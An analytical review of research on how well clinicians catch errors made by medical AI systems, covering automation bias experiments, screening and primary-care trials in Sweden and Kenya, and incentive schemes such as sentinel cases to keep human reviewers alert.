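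Only the recruiters' results show more undetected errors with a better AI, and that conclusion depends on the doubtful estimate that they caught 95% of the weaker AI's errors. A better AI leading to more undetected errors is still a serious possibility, because professionals followed the advice much more often when the AI was only modestly more accurate. If accuracy had instead risen from 75% to 95%, the AI would have made only 50 errors per 1,000. Recruiters who missed 48% of them would have let 24 through, still more than with the weaker AI on these estimates.

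Two experiments from 2025 varied the automation's reliability but provide less evidence about error detection. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants performed better overall when the automation was more reliable, although their trust did not follow the changes in its reliability. They could have performed better overall while catching a smaller share of the automation's errors, because there were fewer errors to catch.

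Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, gave 36 students an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time while they sorted shapes. They excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the more reliable aid was wrong, reasoning that they weren't engaging with the task. The remaining data probably understate how often people miss a reliable aid's errors, because the exclusion removed the people who followed the aid into its mistakes. The exclusion may still be reasonable in a study of how efficiently people use advice.

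### From the laboratory to the clinic

The errors in these experiments were far more common than those of a good medical AI. The steady cockpit software missed at least one malfunction in eight, and the imperfect recruiting tools were wrong in at least 15% of cases. In the 12-hospital X-ray study, the flagging system missed an urgent collapsed lung about once in 10,850 images. A radiologist who read 100 X-rays a day would encounter such a miss about once every five months. None of the experiments with detection figures tested errors nearly that rare, so they don't show whether the prevalence effect levels off at such low rates or attention collapses.

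The experiments were also short. The 1992 participants spent about 100 minutes with the automation working, and the recruiters spent about an hour on the whole task. Bailey found that monitoring of reliable systems deteriorated with experience, so short experiments probably underestimate the long-term loss. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

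Other differences could make clinicians more careful. A missed cancer matters more to a radiologist than a missed gauge does to a volunteer, and radiologists have reasons to look at each image besides checking the software. But in the mammogram study, qualified radiologists reading real patients' images still missed two and a half times as large a share of the cancers when cancers were rare.

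## How clinicians respond when AI advice is wrong

Several research teams have tested how many AI errors clinicians catch by giving doctors and nurses advice the researchers knew was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

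| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a detection rate, *d*. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives the rate of wrongful overrides, *f*, which was 18% to 20%. The inexperienced radiologists therefore corrected wrong suggestions at about the same rate as they overrode correct ones. At these rates, their review would reduce total errors only if the AI was wrong in more than half of cases. For the very experienced group, the AI would have to be wrong in more than 28% of cases. Some of these disagreements would make no difference to a patient, however, because a "negative" and a "benign" mammogram both lead to routine screening.

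The experiment had no readings without AI, so the gap between the two columns combines the help radiologists got from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. To provide a baseline, 10 readers first interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The study used the tool's real errors, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal images it had wrongly marked.

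Readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the tool missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their eyes fixated on these images only slightly less often with the tool (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47). This suggests that readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them. However, the rate is an average over the whole image, so readers may instead have failed to look in the right place.

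The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly marked images with the tool and 21% without it. The tool marked every area with a suspicion score of at least 10%, and readers may have found the low scores reassuring. On one normal image, the three marks had scores of 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the tool to two with it.

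*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false alarms from an AI misled less experienced readers of brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone and 23% when they saw the AI's finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but experience also gave some protection in the 2023 mammography experiment.

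The missed cancers are the more worrying result for AI-drafted X-ray reports, because a draft that leaves out a collapsed lung is like a mammogram on which the AI failed to mark the tumour. The Nottingham readers did worse on such mammograms than they would have done without AI.

### Physicians trained to question AI

Doctors who know how AI systems fail might be better at resisting wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what large language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically.

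The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on diagnosis, use of evidence and next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%.

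The flawed-advice group also received sound advice on three cases, which raised its average. If its physicians did as well on those cases as the other group did, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians never saw the errors. The effect on those who did was therefore probably larger.

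This trial also had no group without AI and no untrained group. Physicians were still vulnerable to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training, but they might have done even worse without the training. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested another remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Testing people and AI together

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, argue that average scores can hide the cases in which AI does most damage. Since 2020 they have used a method they call Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose a range of difficult cases, including ones that the AI handles well, ones it handles moderately well and ones it gets badly wrong. They measure how people perform on these cases with and without the AI, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance.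 The researchers propose two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work: evaluate people and AI together, and test them when the AI performs badly as well as when it performs well (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

Their largest test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

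*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The decline can exceed 100% because the researchers measured each change in concern as a percentage of the gap between participants' average ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. If those averages were 7 and 4, for example, a 100% decline would mean that a misleading prediction lowered concern for an emergency patient by 3 points, to the level of someone who was not in danger.

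An average could hide this. If predictions were at their best in 90% of cases and at their most misleading in 10% (proportions invented for illustration), the average improvement would be about 43%. A hospital that looked only at that figure would buy the system without learning that nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in one case out of ten.

Adding highlighted data to explain the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away", Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). This casts doubt on rules that rely on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's exemption for some decision support software does.

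The researchers also conclude that participants were still trying. Participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and made mistakes on cases that nurses without AI found easy. If they were indeed trying, this weakens part of the argument that review gets worse as AI becomes more accurate. In the economic models behind that argument, reviewers miss errors because looking for rare ones isn't worth the effort. Reviewers who try hard and still accept a wrong prediction have a different problem. It can occur at any level of accuracy, and higher pay or heavier penalties may not fix it.

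Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and designing the cases requires expertise. Nearly all the participants in this test were students, so the size of the effect among experienced intensive care nurses is uncertain. But the method could give regulators a direct measure, which they now lack, of whether people can avert harm when a system fails. Requirements under the car industry's approach depend partly on that ability.

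### An AI system that gets worse

In the other experiments, the AI made errors at random points or at a steady rate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated a system that breaks down. The participants were 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians, who each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first 10 sounds, 60% of the next 10, 50% of the third 10 and none of the last 10.

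Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first set and 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last set was wrong, so participants caught 58% of those errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly from set to set, so neither fatigue nor harder recordings explains the decline. These participants changed correct answers to match a failing AI. Their final answers were 52% correct in the last set, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

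Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own answers also fell, and among those who answered first, it fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

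The results for the first set support the other side of the debate, because the same participants who failed to protect patients from a broken system did worse with a good one than it did alone. The AI alone was right 90% of the time, and participants using it were right 81% of the time. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have overruled at least 9% of its correct recommendations, more than four times the rate assumed in the earlier calculation of when review does more harm than good.

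The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of breakdowns. All participants went through the sets in the same order. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors. Real breakdowns may also be more gradual or affect only some patients, which would make them harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients. This is an argument for monitoring after release, even where a doctor reviews every output.

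### What such frequent errors can show

All of these experiments included far more errors than a good medical AI makes. The table compares the share of outputs that were wrong with the share of errors that clinicians caught. The figure for physicians given flawed ChatGPT advice is the estimate derived above.

| Clinicians and task | AI outputs that were wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 20% |
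| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 46% |
| Nottingham readers, cancers the AI missed | 47% | 39% |
| AI-trained physicians, written cases | 50% | about 62% |
| Physicians and students, last set of heart sounds | 100% | 58% |

The rows do not show how detection changes with accuracy, because the tasks, people and kinds of error differ. Only the ChatGPT trial randomly assigned similar clinicians to either a more accurate or a less accurate AI, but the more accurate version contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show whether detection rates differed. Schlicker and colleagues also varied accuracy, but always presented the better AI first. The results establish that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that susceptibility grows as AI improves, although people often cite them for that claim.

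Frequent errors in the studies could bias the results in either direction. In automation experiments, people who had seen an aid fail checked it more carefully, and in visual searches people found a larger share of targets when targets were common. This suggests that clinicians who saw a wrong suggestion every few minutes were more alert than those who see one every few months. If so, the detection rates in the table overstate how often clinicians would catch errors in everyday use of an accurate system.

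Other features of the experiments suggest that clinicians might catch more errors in practice. The radiologists in the 2023 study began with 10 perfect suggestions, and the heart-sound participants had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, so both groups had reason to expect far fewer errors than they then saw. A hospital that gives its staff accurate error rates would not mislead them in this way. Participants also knew that no patient would suffer, and in most of the experiments they could not examine the patient or order another test.

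Rarity alone probably makes errors harder to catch, but the heart-sound experiment suggests that this effect may be modest over a short session. If most participants did not notice when the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0%, more frequent errors cannot have made them much more vigilant.

A system that errs rarely would do less total harm than the errors in these experiments did, even if clinicians became worse at detecting its mistakes. In the ChatGPT trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them. If such errors appeared in one case in 100 instead of one in two, they would lower the average score by about 0.2 points. Even if physicians were twice as susceptible to the rarer errors, the average would fall by less than half a point.

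Growing complacency can do only limited harm when reviewers already miss most errors. If the AI made 25% fewer errors, fewer would reach patients even if the inexperienced radiologists, who caught 20% of them, stopped catching any. For the very experienced radiologists, who caught 46%, the AI would have to make about half as many errors to guarantee that fewer reached patients. These experiments therefore support the claim that human review is weak from the start more than the claim that greater accuracy makes patients less safe.

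*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. By contrast, large randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more cancers and precancerous growths in screening. Both findings can be true because an AI that is usually right can improve results overall while making doctors worse on the cases it gets wrong.

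### Evidence from ordinary practice

It is less clear whether clinicians adopt AI advice as readily with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot called PreA interviewed some of the patients before their appointments and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations were 29% shorter with patients who had used PreA on their own than with patients who had not used it.

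To check whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers then trained a program to distinguish notes about patients who had used PreA from notes about those who had not. On a sample of 876 notes, it did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt AI-generated content.

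The trial's design supports a narrower conclusion. Specialists saw the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers chose to prevent copying. Copying is much easier when software places a draft directly in the medical record, as the X-ray system does. The researchers also planted no errors, and when a chatbot's diagnosis is correct, a doctor who adopts it writes the same note as one who reaches it independently. If PreA had misled specialists in 3% of the sampled cases, only about 17 notes would have been affected, and the program could easily have missed them.

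Agreement between the reports and the notes doesn't settle the question. The specialists' diagnoses matched PreA's in about two thirds of the cases, and most of the rest had no written diagnosis to compare. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named PreA's preliminary diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so many of them did take the suggestions into account. But they also had a patient in front of them who could contradict a wrong report, while the participants in the heart-sound experiment had only a recording.

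*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers focus too much on whether clinicians trust and follow AI, and on how well they perform the AI's own task. These measures often fail to show when AI is useful. In the PreA trial, for example, a doctor could use a report to decide what to ask the patient without accepting its diagnosis. An experiment in which clinicians give only a final classification doesn't allow that kind of use.

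A 2026 trial of Google's AMIE system gives more direct evidence that specialists can catch AI errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the system's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). Cardiologists overseeing the system caught most of them, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. These errors arose naturally and were much rarer than those in the planted-error experiments. But many were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and the 6.5% excludes any that the cardiologists missed.

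Clinicians may also follow wrong advice from colleagues. In double reading, a second radiologist reviews a mammogram after a first reader has given an opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared AI and human first readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. A hospital that replaced its AI with a human first reader might therefore gain accuracy, but its second readers would probably correct a smaller share of the first reader's mistakes.

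## Patient outcomes, and whether adding a clinician to AI helps

Clinicians who miss many of an AI system's errors may still treat patients better with it than without it. Experiments with planted errors can't show whether this happens, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong and the clinicians' decisions don't affect real patients. Two large randomised trials followed patients in ordinary care, one in Swedish breast screening and one in Kenyan primary care.

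### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The Swedish trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

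The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists still decided whether to call each woman back for more tests.

The table also includes counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same women. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that is diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening.

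| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

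The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the interval cancer rates imply that only about 11 fewer turned up later (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early saves lives if they would eventually have become dangerous, but otherwise leads to needless treatment. If both groups had contained the same 355 cancers, 82 interval cancers would mean a sensitivity of 77%, a gain of about 3 points instead of 7. In the AI group's favour, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

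The trial is the best clinical evidence that a hospital can relax one safety requirement when it has a good AI system. More than nine in ten women had their mammograms read by one person instead of two, with no sign that they were worse off. But a person still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the AI could have worked alone.

The trial's 2023 safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), covers roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group and shows where those readers were useful.

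| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists spent about 100 hours reading the lowest-scoring mammograms for each cancer they found among them, at the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Leaving those mammograms to the AI would have removed two thirds of the remaining readings and lost at most 6 of the 244 cancers, but the trial did not test this. The safety analysis came too early to count the cancers that single readers had missed.

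People in search experiments tend to miss targets that are rare, as cancer is at a rate of one in 5,000. Lång and colleagues deliberately used this tendency. They expected a low score to make readers less likely to raise false alarms, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. However, they warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much if studies show it to be safe.

The two sets of results allow a rough check for such a decline. Among the last 13,000 or so women in the AI group, screening found about 7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6 among the first 40,000. Some of that difference may come from late confirmations. The check is also weak because 85% of the cancers in the safety analysis were on mammograms that scored 10, so a decline among lower-scoring mammograms would hardly show. Sixteen radiologists at one centre, most of them experienced, did all the readings.

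Radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme also found more cancers with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 screenings compared with 5.7 without it, and in Denmark detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither programme assigned women at random, so differences between the women may explain part of the gain.

### A second check in Kenyan clinics

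In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often diagnose and treat patients without a doctor. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of these officers, at 16 clinics around Nairobi, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem. The officers treated 9,691 patients in the trial.

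The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). In the raw counts, the odds were about 8% higher with AI (odds ratio 1.08).

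Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the uneven spread of patients is a likely cause. One clinic, Pipeline, contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while Zimmerman contributed 401 without and 1,088 with. If patients were sicker at the clinics where more of them had AI-assisted officers, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was. These invented figures show how:

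| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 75 of 1,500 (5.0%) | 100 of 2,500 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 112 of 4,000 (2.8%) |

The AI cuts the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis largely removes this distortion by comparing patients at the same clinic.

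The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The AI may have modestly reduced failures or had no effect, but it is unlikely to have increased them by much.

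The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a smaller difference would take about 139,000 people.

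The AI had a clearer effect on the care that officers recorded. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits at the same network had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Better diagnoses should help patients eventually, but many primary care patients recover even after a wrong one, so a large improvement in diagnosis can improve outcomes only slightly.

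### Clinicians, AI, and both together

Neither trial included a group in which AI worked alone, so neither can show whether the clinician improved on the AI. Another Swedish screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering this because it compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms, including AI alone. AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

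Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised detection by about 6%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that adding AI to two radiologists also beat conventional reading. "AI alone" still involved people, because the mammograms it flagged went to a consensus conference.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, on which the JAMA Perspective relies, covered 106 experiments across many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

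This pattern supports the case for lighter human review once AI outperforms clinicians at a task. But it comes from comparing different experiments, most of them outside medicine, rather than from tracking one system as it improves.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found similar results. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the combinations beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. The seven-point gain is encouraging for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool, since that decision should rest on how doctors perform with and without it. To decide whether to let the AI work without a doctor, the hospital has to compare the combination with AI alone.

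Hindustan Times also describes a 2026 study in *Nature* of an autonomous system called MIRA. In 311 cases with simulated health records, MIRA made the correct diagnosis 87.8% of the time and physicians 78.1%. The study compared AI alone with physicians alone, but it indicates how good a reviewer would have to be to improve on MIRA's diagnoses.

MIRA was wrong in about 38 cases and right in about 273. A physician who corrected half of its errors would fix 19 cases, but this would improve overall accuracy only if the physician also changed fewer than 19 of the 273 correct diagnoses, or about 7%, to wrong ones. The radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment overrode 18% to 20% of correct suggestions. But if MIRA's errors and the physicians' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 8 cases. A reviewer who always chose the correct diagnosis when either had it could then raise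 accuracy to about 97%, so physicians may know enough to improve considerably on MIRA's results, if they could tell when to override it.

### Good advice that clinicians don't use

Agarwal and colleagues found no average gain from AI assistance in a study of 227 radiologists, and their results suggest why clinicians often fail to improve on AI. Ramesh and colleagues report that the AI alone was better than 78% of these radiologists at separating abnormal X-rays from normal ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. The radiologists also treated those predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions and their own judgments drew on the same image.

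A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own becomes too confident when the two agree. Suppose the radiologist starts with even odds that a lung has collapsed, then sees a faint line that makes a collapse three times as likely as not, or 75%. The AI flags the image because of the same line. The flag adds no new evidence, but a radiologist who counts the line twice reaches odds of nine to one, or 90%. When the radiologist and the AI disagree, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight keeps wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

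Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a mathematical model around this double counting. In the model, AI helps a clinician only if the new information it provides outweighs the harm from combining the two sources badly. What happens as the AI improves depends on how much of its information the clinician already has:

- With little overlap, the clinician and AI together do best at first, and AI alone does best once it is good enough.
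- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the clinician worse, a better one helps, and a very good one does best alone.
- With high overlap, the assisted clinician is never the best choice. The clinician should work alone until the AI is better, and then the AI should.

On this account, a radiologist who sees only the image the AI has already analysed would add less than a doctor who has examined the patient. The model predicts that AI alone will eventually outperform clinicians using AI in every case, but only if clinicians never get better at using it. If they learned to avoid double counting, extra information could no longer make their decisions worse.

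Clinicians also under-use AI in ordinary practice. In the Kenyan trial, family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The reviewers considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified. At least 634 of those decisions involved good advice, since the reviewers rated the advice good in all but 82 cases. In most of the 634, officers probably ignored the advice or used only part of it.

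This helps explain how the AI could improve officers' work without a clear effect on patients. It also means the trial is poor evidence of how much the AI's advice could help if officers followed it.

### Harms too rare for a trial to see

Clinicians at the same clinics sometimes neglected good advice and still accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had asked the tool's first version for advice. The advice included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, most often an inappropriate drug. Officers fully or partly adopted that recommendation in 67 of those visits, so they caught only 42% of these errors.

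The AI also reduced a risk in the officer's own notes in 118 visits. It therefore made more visits safer than it made more dangerous, even though officers missed most of the harmful advice. This count treats all harms as equal, but the reviewers considered only 37 of the 115 recommendations a major safety concern, and a follow-up found no patient injured by the advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it.

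When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it. When they could not see it, 38.8% still matched because the doctors had made the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. In experiments without such a baseline, every match with a wrong suggestion can appear to be caused by the AI. Doctors in the study could not use outside references as they normally would, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

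Average gains can hide such harm, and even a large trial may be too small to reveal the worst cases. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without AI died or went into hospital. The confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds with AI to 94% higher. If the AI's advice killed one patient in 10,000, it is more likely than not that none of the 4,693 patients in the AI group would have died from it.

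The Swedish trial was much larger, but its confidence interval does not rule out an 18% increase in cancers found between screenings (interval cancers), or about 17 more among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The available evidence gives no reason to expect an increase, since the AI group had fewer large or invasive interval cancers.

Trials can miss rare benefits too. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi who seemed to have a cold until the AI flagged his fast heart rate. The clinical officer listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The officer says she would have sent him home without the alert. If he had then recovered from the cold and stayed well for two weeks, the missed defect might not have counted as a failure under the trial's main outcome.

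### When one system gets better

A direct test of whether greater accuracy makes patients safer would have to give similar clinicians a more accurate and a less accurate version of the same system. Neither the Swedish nor the Kenyan trial did this. The Kenyan tool changed between its safety review and the trial, but the shares of unsafe advice found in each (7.8% and 4.2%) don't measure an improvement, because the review covered a range of visits and the trial's reviewers looked only at red alerts.

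Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared versions of the AI from the Swedish trial, but without radiologists using them. They ran the trial version and a newer one on 117,709 past mammograms from Norway, where radiologists had found 737 cancers without AI. The old version gave the top score of 10 to 642 of these cancers, and the new version gave it to 689.

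Under the Swedish rule, 95 of the cancers would have had only one reader with the old version, and 48 with the new one. If single readers missed 20% of these cancers with the old version, they would miss 19. They would have to miss 40% with the new version to miss as many. With the new version, cancers would also be about half as common among the mammograms with one reader, which might make each harder to find. But in Wolfe's search experiment, even a tenfold drop in frequency did not quite double the share of targets that people missed. On that evidence, the new version would probably leave fewer cancers undetected, even if readers were somewhat less attentive.

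The new version was no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 89 of 200, compared with 90 for the old version. It also scored some cancers lower than before, including 11 that radiologists had found at screening and 24 interval cancers. If a hospital installed it, fewer cancers overall would have only one reader, but these 35 would lose their second reader.

New errors of this kind may be especially hard to catch. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which updates that made an AI more accurate could make the people using it perform worse. Users learn from experience where a system is reliable, and an update can introduce mistakes in the cases they have learned to trust. A radiologist who had never seen the old version give a certain kind of tumour a low score would have little reason to look for that error after the update.

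## Whether human review can be kept effective when errors are rare

If reviewers caught the same share of an AI system's errors even as errors became rarer, every gain in accuracy would reduce the number of undetected errors. To keep the detection rate steady, researchers have proposed rewarding reviewers for staying alert, warning them about doubtful outputs, and changing when they see the AI's answer or which cases they read.

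### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

A sentinel case is a case with a known AI error, inserted to test or reward a reviewer's attention. Yin and colleagues, who showed that pay based on accuracy becomes ever more expensive as AI improves, propose a bonus for correcting sentinel cases instead. For each task, the employer decides at random, with probability ρ, whether to replace the AI's output with a wrong one. Reviewers know ρ and the bonus, b, but not which tasks are sentinels. If effort e catches a share e of errors and costs the reviewer e²/2, the reviewer's expected gain per task is

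ρ × b × e − e²/2

This is largest when e = ρ × b, whatever the AI's own error rate. With sentinels in 2% of tasks and a bonus of 25, effort is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer catches half of all errors, real and planted. The employer pays only for sentinels that the reviewer corrects, so the expected cost is 0.02 × 25 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. If the AI's error rate were 1%, getting the same effort by paying for every correct output would cost almost 50 per task.

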